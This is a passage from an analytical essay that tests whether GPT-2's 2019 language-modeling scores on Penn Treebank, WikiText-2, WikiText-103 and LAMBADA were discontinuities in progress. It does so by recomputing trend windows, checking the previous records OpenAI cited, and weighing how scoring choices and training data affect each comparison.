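The range of one to nine years therefore depends on OpenAI's choice of previous record. Measured against the actual record, GPT-2 was between about four months and four years ahead. The two records differ by only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the change comes from their dates. The actual record was set earlier, so the field was improving almost twice as fast after November 2017 and had gone longer without a new record when GPT-2 arrived.

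The undefined result shows a more general weakness in the method. The number of years grows without limit as the previous rate of progress approaches zero, so a model can appear further ahead just because earlier progress was slow. This is partly why the estimates of 7.6 and 8.8 years are so large.

The same mistaken date on a website can put GPT-2 infinitely far ahead of the trend or slightly behind it, depending on the window used. AI Impacts ends its window at the last record, which with the wrong date would be August 2017. Perplexity would then have fallen by 10.8 points a year since September 2014, and GPT-2's advance would equal about one year of progress. Because nearly a year and a half would have passed since that record, GPT-2 would be half a year behind the trend on perplexity and level with it on log loss.

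### Which earlier results should count?

The table of records starts with a network whose weights stayed fixed during the test and ends with networks that used dynamic evaluation. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from dynamic evaluation, which researchers could add to almost any model. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed. According to NLP-progress, the best single model with fixed weights before GPT-2 had a perplexity of 52.38. Takase and colleagues published it in August 2018.

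GPT-2's perplexity was 16.6 points lower than that model's. At the rate of progress since September 2014, that lead equals 2.1 years of progress on perplexity and 3.3 on log loss. At the rate since November 2017, when Yang and colleagues reported a fixed-weight score of 54.44, it equals 6.0 and 7.5 years. Comparing fixed-weight scores is better for judging the networks themselves. Dynamic evaluation should count when judging how well anyone could predict this text at the time, because it was available to every group and produced valid scores.

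The starting point is also questionable, because the 78.4 from Zaremba and colleagues was a record only for single models. In 2014 they also got 68.7 by averaging the predictions of 38 networks, and they cite a 2012 combination of several kinds of model that had already reached 72.9. If the window starts from 68.7 and ends with the true record of 46.34, the earlier progress looks slower, and GPT-2's lead grows from 0.5 to 1.0 years on perplexity and from 1.1 to 1.7 years on log loss.

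GPT-2's de-tokenizers, by contrast, increased its lead. They improved its perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, so without them it might have scored between 38.26 and 40.76, though Radford and colleagues give no separate figure for the gain on Penn Treebank. In the calculation that gave 8.8 years, adding 2.5 points to GPT-2's perplexity reduces its advance in log loss from 0.263 to 0.196 and its lead to 6.4 years. Adding 5 points reduces them to 0.133 and 4.2 years. If GPT-2 is instead compared with the true record, using perplexity and the period from 2014, adding 5 points would put it about a month behind the trend.

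### Is this a robust discontinuity?

GPT-2's Penn Treebank score is not a robust discontinuity over any of these periods. The periods that start in 2014 or 2016 include enough results to count as a trend, and they put GPT-2 at most about three years ahead, usually closer to one. The larger estimates all depend on the months after November 2017, when successive scores differed so little that noise and imprecise dates could change the estimate by several years.

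The ten-year threshold was almost impossible to reach here, as on other young benchmarks. With the window from 2014 to the true record, even a model that predicted every word with certainty would have been only 4.5 years ahead on perplexity. On log loss, GPT-2 would have needed a perplexity of about 10 to be ten years ahead, and about 25 to be 3.7 years ahead, the length of the window. Its actual perplexity was 35.76.

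GPT-2's result was an unusually large single step, though. It lowered log loss by 0.259, about half the total reduction from September 2014 to May 2018. The largest earlier step between consecutive records, from 58.3 to 52.8 in the summer of 2017, lowered it by 0.099. GPT-2's step was 2.6 times that size, but researchers had been setting new records every few months, so it amounted to only about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

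## WikiText-2 and WikiText-103: two verdicts on the same test articles

The Penn Treebank estimate depends mainly on which earlier months are used to calculate the rate of progress. The WikiText estimates also depend on how much training text the rival models had. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 test models on the same Wikipedia articles, yet GPT-2 more than halved the record perplexity on WikiText-2 and lowered it by only about 4% on WikiText-103.

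### The shared test articles

Both benchmarks come from *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016). The team collected 28,595 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", and set aside 60 for tuning models and another 60 for testing them. WikiText-103 uses all the remaining articles for training, while WikiText-2 uses only 600. Because the tuning and test articles are the same in both, Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016) treat scores on the two benchmarks as comparable in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*.

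| | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 600 | 28,475 |
| Training words | 2.09 million | 103.2 million |
| Vocabulary | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Share of words replaced by the placeholder | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Test articles | 60 | the same 60 |
| Test words | 245,569 | 245,569 |

The two versions of the test text differ slightly. Each benchmark's vocabulary comes from its own training text, so a rare surname in a test article can appear in the WikiText-103 version but be replaced by the placeholder in the WikiText-2 version.

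### WikiText-2: between half a year and sixteen years

The first record, 80.8, came from an LSTM with a "pointer" that could copy likely words from the previous 100. A learned gate set how much weight the pointer got. Without the pointer, the network scored 100.9. Copying works well on Wikipedia because articles keep repeating their subject. Grave and colleagues give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the article on tigers and 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Their copying method, a cache, needed no training and could look back over 2,000 words. It lowered the record to 68.9. The later records came from the same models as on Penn Treebank.

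| Date | What was new | Perplexity | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | LSTM with a pointer | 80.8 | 4.392 |
| December 2016 | LSTM with a 2,000-word cache | 68.9 | 4.233 |
| August 2017 | AWD-LSTM with a cache | 52.0 | 3.951 |
| September 2017 | AWD-LSTM with dynamic evaluation | 44.3 | 3.791 |
| November 2017 | Mixture of softmaxes, with dynamic evaluation | 40.68 | 3.706 |
| September 2018 | FRAGE, added to the November 2017 model | 39.14 | 3.667 |
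| February 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | 18.34 | 2.909 |

NLP-progress lists no better score than 39.14 from before 2019, so OpenAI seems to have used the right record here. The first and last records before GPT-2 are 1.98 years apart, and GPT-2 followed 0.41 years later. On perplexity, the calculation is:

previous rate = (80.8 − 39.14) ÷ 1.98 = 21.0 points a year

GPT-2's advance = 39.14 − 18.34 = 20.8 points

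discontinuity size = 20.8 ÷ 21.0 − 0.41 = 0.6 years

On log loss, it is:

previous rate = (4.392 − 3.667) ÷ 1.98 = 0.366 a year

GPT-2's advance = 3.667 − 2.909 = 0.758

discontinuity size = 0.758 ÷ 0.366 − 0.41 = 1.7 years

If the window starts in November 2017, perplexity fell by only 1.54 points in 0.85 years, or 1.8 points a year. At that rate, GPT-2's advance equals 11.5 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 11.1 years. Log loss fell by 0.045 a year, which gives a discontinuity of 16.4 years. Both are moderate discontinuities by AI Impacts' definition.

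These estimates aren't robust, because the rate of progress comes from just two scores. If Gong and colleagues had scored 38.98 instead of 39.14, the estimate based on perplexity would have dropped below ten years. The estimate based on log loss is more robust, since their score would have had to be about 38.3 for it to fall below ten years.

With the window from 2016, on the other hand, even a perfect model would have been only 1.4 years ahead on perplexity and 9.6 years ahead on log loss. Still, GPT-2 lowered log loss by 0.758 in one step, more than the 0.725 the field had achieved over the benchmark's whole history.

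Most of these records also relied on a cache or dynamic evaluation, which work especially well on repetitive articles. Dynamic evaluation lowered the perplexity of Gong and colleagues' model from 59.73 to 39.14. Before GPT-2, the best score from a single model with fixed weights was 58.03, in August 2018. Against that score, with the window still starting from 80.8, GPT-2 was 2.9 years ahead on perplexity and 6.2 years ahead on log loss.

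### WikiText-103: level with the trend

Grave and colleagues also tested their cache on WikiText-103, where it scored 40.8. Later the same month, Dauphin and colleagues set a record of 37.2 that stood for over a year. They used a convolutional network, which processes a stretch of words in parallel instead of one at a time.

| Date | What was new | Perplexity | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | LSTM with a 2,000-word cache | 40.8 | 3.709 |
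| December 2016 | Gated convolutional network | 37.2 | 3.616 |
| March 2018 | QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM | 33.0 | 3.497 |
| March 2018 | LSTM with several added memories | 29.2 | 3.374 |
| September 2018 | Transformer with adaptive inputs | 20.5 | 3.020 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | 18.3 | 2.907 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | 17.48 | 2.861 |

The QRNN's main advantage was speed. According to *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018), it trained to a record score in 12 hours on a single graphics processor, while an LSTM would have been about three times slower.

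The largest drop came with the move to Transformers. *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) used 1,024 numbers to represent each of the 20,000 most frequent words but only 64 for each of the 200,000 rarest, which saved parameters and reduced overfitting on rare words. A standard Transformer still processed a long article in separate segments, each with no access to the one before. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by storing the model's internal results from the previous segment so that the next one could use them.

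The first version of *Transformer-XL* appeared on 9 January 2019, 36 days before GPT-2. Starting the window with the 37.2 from December 2016 gives:

previous rate = (37.2 − 18.3) ÷ 2.05 = 9.2 points a year

GPT-2's advance = 18.3 − 17.48 = 0.82 points

discontinuity size = 0.82 ÷ 9.2 − 0.10 = −0.01 years

GPT-2's advance on WikiText-103 equaled 32 days of progress and came 36 days after the previous best result, so GPT-2 was four days behind the trend. Measured in log loss, the rate was 0.346 a year and the advance was 0.046, so GPT-2 was 12 days ahead. The choice of window changed the WikiText-2 estimate by more than a decade, but it matters very little here.

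| Start of rate window | Perplexity | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 (37.2) | 4 days behind | 12 days ahead |
| March 2018 (29.2) | 14 days behind | 8 days behind |
| September 2018 (20.5) | 2 days ahead | 6 days ahead |

GPT-2's lead of 0.82 points is also smaller than the effect of some routine scoring choices. Baevski and Auli first scored their model on separate blocks of up to 512 words, so it had almost no context for the words at the start of each block. When they gave the same model 480 words of earlier text before each scored stretch, perplexity fell from 20.51 to 19.03 without further training. Longer training blocks and still more context brought it to 18.70, the score in their February 2019 revision. The record holder in early 2019 could therefore have depended on how much context each team gave its model.

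### Why the answers differ

The verdicts differ because the record GPT-2 had to beat was a perplexity of 39.14 on WikiText-2 and 18.3 on WikiText-103, while its own scores were within a point of each other. Earlier progress was similar on the two benchmarks, at least over the full windows, with log loss falling by 0.366 a year on WikiText-2 and 0.346 on WikiText-103.

The records differ mainly because WikiText-103 models had about fifty times as much Wikipedia text to learn from. Grave and colleagues had shown this effect in 2016 by training nearly the same plain LSTM on both benchmarks. It scored 99.3 with the small training text and 48.7 with the large one, a difference in log loss of 0.712. GPT-2's advance on WikiText-2 was 0.758, slightly more than the LSTM gained from the additional Wikipedia text.

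More text also made larger networks worthwhile. The model that held the WikiText-2 record had 35 million parameters, and Transformer-XL had 257 million. Some of the techniques behind the WikiText-2 records also help less when text is plentiful. The cache lowered the LSTM's perplexity by about 30% on WikiText-2 but about 16% on WikiText-103. Grave and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare methods on relatively large datasets.

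This also explains why the estimates of 11 and 16 years are misleading. They are based on the assumption that the slowdown on WikiText-2 after November 2017 was the field's normal pace, but it was probably specific to models trained on two million words. On the same test articles, perplexity fell from 37.2 to 18.3 between November 2017 and January 2019 for models trained on the larger text.

### How closely the two tests match

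The placeholder for rare words makes up more of the test material than the published 2.6%. Merity and colleagues, in their paper on the AWD-LSTM, counted it 11,540 times in WikiText-2's validation text, or 5.3% of the words. The 2.6% figure is probably for the training text, whose words determined the vocabulary. The two versions of the test articles may therefore differ in about one word in twenty.

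The placeholder is easy to predict for a model trained on the benchmark, because it is common and the model doesn't have to work out which word it replaces. It also tends to recur, so the cache helped with it more than with any other word, and nearly five times as much as with the runner-up, "Meridian". A WikiText-103 model has to predict more of the actual rare words, which makes its version of the test harder, so the comparison above probably understates how much the extra training text helped.

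Task-trained models also have the advantage of knowing the vocabulary in advance. *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2016) points out that a word-level model can be sure every test word is on its list, while a model that predicts characters has to allow for every possible spelling. GPT-2 also has to allow for every possible spelling. The paper's byte-level model needed 1.2649 bits per byte. At 5.1165 bytes per word, that is 6.47 bits per word, or a perplexity of 88.8.

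Sub-word pieces also don't seem to help on this text. Baevski and Auli trained the same kind of Transformer on WikiText-103 with sub-word and word-level vocabularies, then converted the results to scores per word. The sub-word version scored 23.45, worse than the best word-level version's 20.51. This is evidence against Merity's suspicion that such scores favor sub-word models.

For GPT-2, the effect of the placeholder is harder to work out. Radford and colleagues give scores for all four sizes of the model:

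| Parameters | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 29.41 | 37.50 |
| 345 million | 22.76 | 26.37 |
| 762 million | 19.93 | 22.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.34 | 17.48 |

The three smaller models did worse on WikiText-103 than on WikiText-2, as expected if its extra rare words are hard to predict, but the largest did better. From the second-largest model to the largest, log loss fell by 0.083 on WikiText-2 and by 0.232 on WikiText-103. If the texts differ only in one word in twenty, and all the extra improvement came from those words, the larger model must have given each of them about twenty times as much probability as the smaller one. Real names can also help a model predict the words around them, but the improvement still seems large for a doubling in model size. OpenAI may have prepared or scored the two texts differently.

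If the largest model had done worse on WikiText-103 than on WikiText-2 by the same proportion as the 762-million-parameter model did, it would have scored about 20.3. That would have missed the record and put it four or five months behind the trend.

Attempts to check the published figures have been inconclusive. Lightrun's *Perplexity number of wikitext-103 on gpt-2 don't match the paper*, a repost of a software forum thread, includes one user's June 2019 scores for the smallest GPT-2: 23.85 on WikiText-2, 28.19 on WikiText-103 and 29.01 on the raw articles, which have no placeholders. Another user got 48.4 on WikiText-103. None of these scores matches OpenAI's, and the first user's script averaged losses in an unusual way, so they are only rough evidence. They do suggest that GPT-2 predicts the articles better when placeholders replace more of the rare words.

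### Which is the better measure?

The WikiText-2 comparison has the advantage of a clear margin, since GPT-2 led by 20.8 points, far more than the effect of the scoring choices discussed here. Even if cleaning up the benchmark's formatting lowered GPT-2's score by the full 5 points, it would otherwise still have scored about 23 against a record of 39. WikiText-2 is also closer to the usual situation in language modeling, where a hundred million words of matching text aren't available. For a new genre or a specialist subject, the comparison with models trained on two million words is more informative.

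WikiText-103 is a poor guide to which model was best because the margin is small. Its large training text also overlaps with the test. Radford and colleagues found that one of the 60 test articles appears in the training text, as do 9.09% of the test's eight-word sequences, while 2.42% of those sequences appear in GPT-2's training text. If Transformer-XL had memorized the repeated article perfectly, and that article was of average length, its score on the other 59 would be about 19.2. GPT-2's lead over it would then roughly double but still amount to less than three months of progress.

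Even so, WikiText-103 is the better measure of progress at predicting encyclopedia text. Its training articles had been free to download since 2016, and only competitors for the WikiText-2 record were barred from using them. So the 39.14 that GPT-2 beat was never the best score on the test articles. Dauphin and colleagues had reached 37.2 on the harder version of the same test almost two years before Gong and colleagues set that record.

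Combining the two histories gives a single list of the best scores on the shared articles, regardless of training text. The list starts at a perplexity of 80.8 in September 2016 and ends at Transformer-XL's 18.3. Against the trend in that list, GPT-2 was 25 days behind on perplexity and 10 days behind on log loss. The earlier rate of progress is somewhat inflated, because much of the first big drop came from switching to the larger training text. But GPT-2's lead on WikiText-2 also came largely from more training text, and the combined list counts such gains for both GPT-2 and the earlier models.

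## LAMBADA: an elevenfold fall in perplexity with almost no trend behind it

GPT-2's largest gain in perplexity was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. OpenAI's paper gives the previous record as 99.8 and GPT-2's score as 8.63. That is more than an elevenfold fall, compared with about a twofold fall on WikiText-2. But very few groups had published perplexities on LAMBADA before. Depending on which of their scores we use to estimate the earlier rate of progress, GPT-2 was anywhere from two years behind the trend to 146 years ahead of it.

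### Guessing the last word

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) collects passages from unpublished novels whose last word people can guess only after reading the whole passage. In one, a frightened narrator begs not to have to wear chains. In the last sentence, Sergei is surprised by the plea but puts down the ..., and the missing word is "chains". Someone who saw only that sentence might guess "gun" or "phone".

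The team first ran four simple language models over the candidate passages and threw out any passage where one of them gave the correct word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Two people in turn had to guess the word from the full passage. Then up to ten others had three attempts each to guess it from the last sentence alone, and the team kept the passage only if they all failed. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people survived, leaving 4,869 for tuning models and 5,153 for testing them.

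Almost half of the answers are names, and about four in five of all answers appear earlier in the passage. The reader has to infer the rest. In one passage the answer is "coffee", and the narrator has toast, fruit and cold water under a tree, which almost makes up for the lack of it.

Accuracy on LAMBADA is how often a model's first guess is exactly the right word. Perplexity is calculated only on the last word of each passage, while other benchmarks average over all the words. GPT-2's perplexity of 8.63 means it gave the correct word a geometric mean probability of about 12%, while a perplexity of 99.8 corresponds to 1%. OpenAI has put human perplexity at about 1 to 2, but according to *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), this was probably an educated guess.

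### Where the earlier perplexities come from

OpenAI credits the 99.8 to Grave and colleagues, but their paper contains no such score for LAMBADA. They report a perplexity of 138 on the development set, the passages meant for tuning. The nearest number, in the table next to the one for LAMBADA, is 99.9, their result on text8, a sample of Wikipedia. OpenAI probably copied the wrong figure. Measured from 138, GPT-2's improvement was closer to sixteenfold than elevenfold.

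| Date | Model | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | N-gram model with a cache | 768 | – |
| December 2016 | LSTM with a cache | 138 | – |
| July 2018 | Universal Transformer | 134 | 142 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | – | 8.63 |

The perplexity of 768 is the best baseline that Paperno and colleagues published with the benchmark. It came from an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. The 2018 scores are from *Universal Transformers*, by Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues. Their network applies the same layer repeatedly and computes how many repetitions to use for each word. It predicted 19% of the test words correctly, the previous best that OpenAI cites for language models. An ordinary Transformer in the same experiment had a perplexity of 7,321 and an accuracy of zero.

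These models were trained and tested somewhat differently from GPT-2. Paperno and colleagues limited their models' vocabulary to the 60,000 most frequent words, which include only 95% of the answers in the development set. Grave and colleagues used a list of 93,215 words, while GPT-2 can build any word from smaller pieces. But the earlier models could train on 203 million words from other novels in the same collection, while GPT-2 learned from web pages.

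The text may have differed too. Radford and colleagues used a version of LAMBADA without preprocessing. *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension* (Hoang, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) prints its passages in lower case, with some contractions split in two. Capital letters make names easier to spot, and names are the most common kind of answer. OpenAI's paper does not measure whether this helped GPT-2.

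### Two years behind or 146 years ahead

Two earlier scores are enough for AI Impacts' formula, and the first two are from 20 June and 13 December 2016, 0.48 years apart. GPT-2 followed 2.17 years after the second. With the correct figure of 138, the calculation on log loss is:

previous rate = (6.644 − 4.927) ÷ 0.48 = 3.56 a year

GPT-2's advance = 4.927 − 2.155 = 2.772

discontinuity size = 2.772 ÷ 3.56 − 2.17 = −1.4 years

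GPT-2 therefore comes out well behind the trend, despite the biggest improvement on any of the benchmarks examined here. The other possible windows give very different answers:

| Rate window | Perplexity | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2016, with OpenAI's 99.8 | 2.1 years behind | 1.6 years behind |
| June to December 2016, with 138 | 2.1 years behind | 1.4 years behind |
| June 2016 to July 2018 | 0.2 years behind | 2.6 years ahead |
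| December 2016 to July 2018 | 49 years ahead | 146 years ahead |

The last two rows use development-set scores for the earlier models because Grave and colleagues reported no test score. On log loss, the last row would count as a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. That result depends on a fall from 138 to 134 over a year and a half. Dehghani and colleagues list the older score as 139, which would reduce the 146 years to 117.

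### Why neither rate is a trend

Nobody can have expected the rate from 2016 to continue. If log loss had kept falling by 3.56 a year, it would have reached zero, a perfect score, in May 2018. A perfect model released on the same day as GPT-2 would therefore have been nine months behind that trend.

The starting point was high because of how Paperno and colleagues had built the test. With their cutoff of 0.00175, each of the four filtering models would have had a perplexity above 571 on the remaining passages. They wrote that standard language models were "bound to fail on it by design", and they called their experiments very preliminary.

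A crude rule that uses no knowledge of English would have beaten the LAMBADA paper's best baseline. A program could divide 83% of its probability evenly among the 75 or so words in the passage and the rest evenly over a vocabulary of 93,215. If the answer is in the passage 83% of the time, the program's perplexity would be about 400.

Grave and colleagues used the same fact about the test in a more refined way, adding a cache to their LSTM that makes words from the passage more likely. The cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138. That lowered log loss by 3.39, more than GPT-2's whole advance of 2.77. On a control set of ordinary passages from the same novels, where the answer is in the passage only 14% of the time, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. The steep fall of 2016 was therefore mostly a one-time correction for an unusual feature of LAMBADA.

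The flat stretch after 2016 is just as unreliable as a measure of progress. Language models were improving quickly on other benchmarks, and the record perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 37.2 to 29.2 between December 2016 and March 2018. Accuracy on LAMBADA was rising too, but the groups responsible mostly used systems that choose an answer from the passage, and they reported accuracy instead of perplexity. The 146-year figure therefore comes from comparing two isolated papers, and there is no sign that the field spent a year and a half trying and failing to lower this perplexity.

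### Systems that pick a word from the passage

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, treated the last sentence as a question and the words before it as the possible answers. Their systems assign a probability to each position in the passage, add the probabilities for positions that hold the same word, and choose the word with the highest total. They trained these systems on 1.6 million passages in which the answer appeared earlier. The best one was right 49.0% of the time. The previous record, 7.3%, came from picking a capitalized word from the passage at random.

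A reader of this kind chooses among a few dozen words instead of tens of thousands, but it always fails when the answer isn't in the passage, which limits its accuracy to about 81% on the test set. It is also specialized for this task. On the control passages, the best reader scored 9.3%, while an ordinary LSTM language model scored 21.9%.

Dehghani and colleagues tested the Universal Transformer under both sets of rules. It scored 19% when it had to predict the word openly and 56.25% when it could choose from the words in the passage. That 37-point difference, for the same network design, is slightly larger than the 34 points by which GPT-2 beat the record for open prediction.

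| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Random capitalized word | 7.3% |
| October 2016 | First readers | 49.0% |
| March 2017 | Reader with links between mentions of the same thing | 51.6% |
| April 2018 | Improved version of those links | 55.69% |
| July 2018 | Universal Transformer as a reader | 56.25% |
| 2018 | Discriminative language model | 58.9% |
| October 2018 | Reader with entity tracking | 59.23% |
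| February 2019 | GPT-2 with a stop-word filter | 63.24% |

The record GPT-2 beat came from Hoang and colleagues. They took a simple reading model that scored 55.60% and gave it extra information about each word, such as whether it was a person's name and who was probably speaking. They also trained it to predict when names would recur. GPT-2 had no such help tracking characters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that language models can track entities at a human level with only 410 million parameters.

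People do better than any of these systems. One of Chu and colleagues guessed 86 of 100 passages from the development set correctly.

### What the stop-word filter changes

GPT-2's top prediction was correct 52.66% of the time. Radford and colleagues found that most of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. GPT-2 was predicting the next word of a text, without any information that this word had to end the sentence. They therefore filtered out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), which raised accuracy to 63.24%.

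The filter relies on human knowledge of the benchmark, as the de-tokenizers do. But the people who took the test knew they were guessing a last word and had more help than GPT-2. Chu and colleagues had already given older language models a stricter filter, which allowed only words that appeared in the passage and weren't stop words. The models' accuracy rose from almost zero to between 9.2% and 11.8%. Radford and colleagues say that limiting GPT-2 to words in the passage would hurt its results, since 19% of the answers don't appear there.

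The filter probably also affects the published accuracy of the smaller GPT-2 models. In a Hugging Face forum post, *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, a user reports 32.6% accuracy for the smallest model, compared with 45.99% in OpenAI's paper. The user's perplexity was much closer to the paper's, at 40.1 against 35.13. A missing filter would explain most of this pattern, because it could lower accuracy by 13 points without changing perplexity much.

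### Years of progress on accuracy

Chu and colleagues first posted their paper on 26 October 2016, and Hoang and colleagues posted theirs on 5 October 2018, 1.94 years later. GPT-2 came 0.36 years after that. Against all systems, with the filter:

previous rate = (59.23 − 49.0) ÷ 1.94 = 5.27 points a year

GPT-2's advance = 63.24 − 59.23 = 4.01 points

discontinuity size = 4.01 ÷ 5.27 − 0.36 = 0.4 years

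This is a lead of about five months. It shrinks to about three if the 49.0% result first appeared in the paper's February 2017 revision, and to two if the window starts with the April 2018 record. Using the logarithm of the error rate, as AI Impacts suggested for image recognition, gives a lead of half a year. Without the filter, GPT-2 would have fallen 6.6 points short of the record.

For language models only, the window runs from the 0.1% of the best 2016 baseline to the Universal Transformer's 19%, a rise of 9.2 points a year over 2.05 years. GPT-2 followed 0.60 years later. Since the Universal Transformer had no filter, the fairest comparison is with GPT-2's 52.66%:

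discontinuity size = (52.66 − 19) ÷ 9.2 − 0.60 = 3.1 years

| Compared with | GPT-2 without the filter | GPT-2 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 1.6 years behind | 0.4 years ahead |
| Language models only | 3.1 years ahead | 4.2 years ahead |

A ten-year discontinuity was impossible in either comparison, because even a model that guessed every word correctly would have been about seven years ahead of all systems and eight years ahead of language models.

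The five-month estimate is more reliable because it follows a series of records that rose by a few points at a time. The estimate of three or four years uses only two scores, and the first is close to zero because the benchmark's makers had removed whatever simple language models could predict. If the filtered n-gram model's 11.8% from October 2016 replaces that first score, the earlier rate of progress falls by more than half, and GPT-2 is 7.4 years ahead without its filter and 9.9 years ahead with it.

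It isn't clear which systems count as language models. Nabizadeh, Singh and Klakow's *Outperforming Neural Readers Using Broad-Context Discriminative Language Modeling* reports 58.9% accuracy for what it calls a discriminative language model. The model ranks candidate words by combining features such as word counts and links between sentences, and a small neural network then chooses among the top ten. One feature estimates how likely a word is to end a sentence, the same idea as GPT-2's filter. Removing that feature lowered accuracy to 55.6%.

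If this system counts as a language model, the previous best for language models was almost as high as the record for readers, and GPT-2's lead of several years disappears. But Nabizadeh and colleagues tuned their system on LAMBADA's development passages to pick a single missing word. GPT-2 and the Universal Transformer learned to predict every word of ordinary text, so the Universal Transformer is the closer comparison, even though using it leaves only two scores for calculating a rate.

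## Task-trained and zero-shot models as the standard of comparison

GPT-2 had thousands of times as much training text as the models that held the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 records, but none of it came from those benchmarks. The extra text gives GPT-2 an advantage over those models, while zero-shot testing puts it at a disadvantage. How far ahead it appears therefore depends on whether it is compared with models trained only on the benchmark's own training text, models that also learn from outside text, or other models tested zero-shot.

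### What each comparison measures

When every model learns from the same 929,000 words, a better score has to come from a better way of learning. In *Mogrifier LSTM*, Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019) make the best case for keeping to models trained only on the benchmark's own data. They argue that researchers often compensate for a model's limited ability to generalize by giving it more data. The larger dataset then needs a larger model, and researchers end up ranking designs by how well they scale. On a small dataset, model size is no longer the limit, so scores reflect generalization more directly. Experiments are also quicker, which leaves computing time for proper controls.

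Rankings on small datasets can differ from rankings on large ones, though. Transformer-XL held the record on WikiText-103, but on Penn Treebank it did about the same as an ordinary, well-tuned LSTM, with a perplexity of 54.5 against 54.6. Scores from training only on a small benchmark are therefore weak evidence of what a design can do with more text.

The case for allowing outside text is that someone who wanted to know in February 2019 how well any program could predict newspaper articles had no reason to care where the program had learned English. The main risk is that the outside text might include the test data.

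Zero-shot testing is the strictest of the three and the best test of generality, because one set of weights has to work on every benchmark without first learning its formatting.

On WikiText-2, outside text probably helped GPT-2 more than the lack of benchmark training hurt it, though the comparison is rough. In October 2021, researchers testing a training system called Hydra fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and got a perplexity of 15.17, compared with 18.34 zero-shot. That is a difference of 0.19 in log loss, if they scored per word and used the largest model, neither of which is certain. The extra Wikipedia text in WikiText-103 lowered the log loss of Grave and colleagues' LSTM by 0.71.

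A comparison that allows training on outside text seems the right one for measuring a discontinuity. Before GPT-2, the best available systems on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 happened to be trained only on each benchmark's own text. The earlier rate of progress therefore comes from models whose training data was more restricted than GPT-2's.

### Zero-shot scores have no earlier trend

There seem to be no comparable zero-shot perplexities on Penn Treebank or WikiText from before GPT-2. Without them, there is no earlier rate of progress to use in AI Impacts' formula, so the discontinuity is undefined.

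LAMBADA is a borderline case because the earlier language models were trained on novels but, like GPT-2, were not trained on the last-word task. If their scores count as zero-shot, comparing GPT-2 with them repeats the earlier LAMBADA comparison, which uses the same two or three unreliable data points.

GPT, the predecessor OpenAI released in 2018, could have supplied one earlier score. Wang, Li and Smola tested it in April 2019, in *Language Models with Transformers*, after retraining only its output layer on each benchmark. It scored 68.79 on Penn Treebank and 80.60 on WikiText-2, far worse than the records. These are perplexities per sub-word piece, and they would be even higher per word. But the model had been trained on stretches of only 64 pieces, and a single score can't give a rate of progress.

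The only zero-shot series from the time is GPT-2's own four sizes, which Radford and colleagues tested on every benchmark:

| Parameters | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 65.85 | 29.41 | 37.50 | 35.13 |
| 345 million | 47.33 | 22.76 | 26.37 | 15.60 |
| 762 million | 40.31 | 19.93 | 22.05 | 10.87 |
| 1,542 million | 35.76 | 18.34 | 17.48 | 8.63 |
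| Previous record | 46.34 | 39.14 | 18.3 | 138 |

Even the smallest model easily beat the previous records on WikiText-2 and LAMBADA. That model is the same size as GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, and WebText contains no links from after December 2017, so OpenAI could probably have set both records in 2018. Only the two largest models beat the record on Penn Treebank, and only the largest did on WikiText-103.

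The four rows show progress with model size rather than over time, since all four scores appeared on the same day. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters doubled 3.7 times and log loss on Penn Treebank fell by 0.61, or about 0.16 per doubling. Converting that into years requires knowing how quickly the field would otherwise have built larger models. The same scores would cover 3.7 years of progress if the largest models had been doubling in size once a year, but only 11 months if they had been doubling every three months.

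Researchers later adopted OpenAI's set of tests for comparing new designs, which produced a history of zero-shot scores. *Block Diffusion* (2025) uses the tests for models trained on a public imitation of WebText, and *Dynamic Chunking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same benchmarks. The 2026 scores are per piece and on validation text, so they can't extend GPT-2's series. Some researchers still train and test models on the same benchmark. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares designs this way on WikiText-103.

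### What happened to the benchmark-only trend

Benchmark-only models kept improving after February 2019, so it is possible to check what a forecast from their trend would have been worth. These are the later records listed by NLP-progress, with the previous records and GPT-2's scores for comparison:

| Date | What was new | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Previous records | 46.34 | 39.14 |
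| June 2019 | Adversarial training | 46.01 | 38.65 |
| September 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 44.8 | 38.6 |
| November 2022 | Mogrifier LSTM with a modified memory cell | 42.9 | 38.0 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | 35.76 | 18.34 |

In the Mogrifier LSTM, the current word's representation and the network's previous output rescale each other several times before the usual LSTM step, so the input for a given word depends on its context. The model's score of 44.8 comes from averaging predictions over 200 random dropout patterns. Without averaging, it scored 45.0. OpenCodePapers gives 44.9 because it has swapped the test and validation scores.

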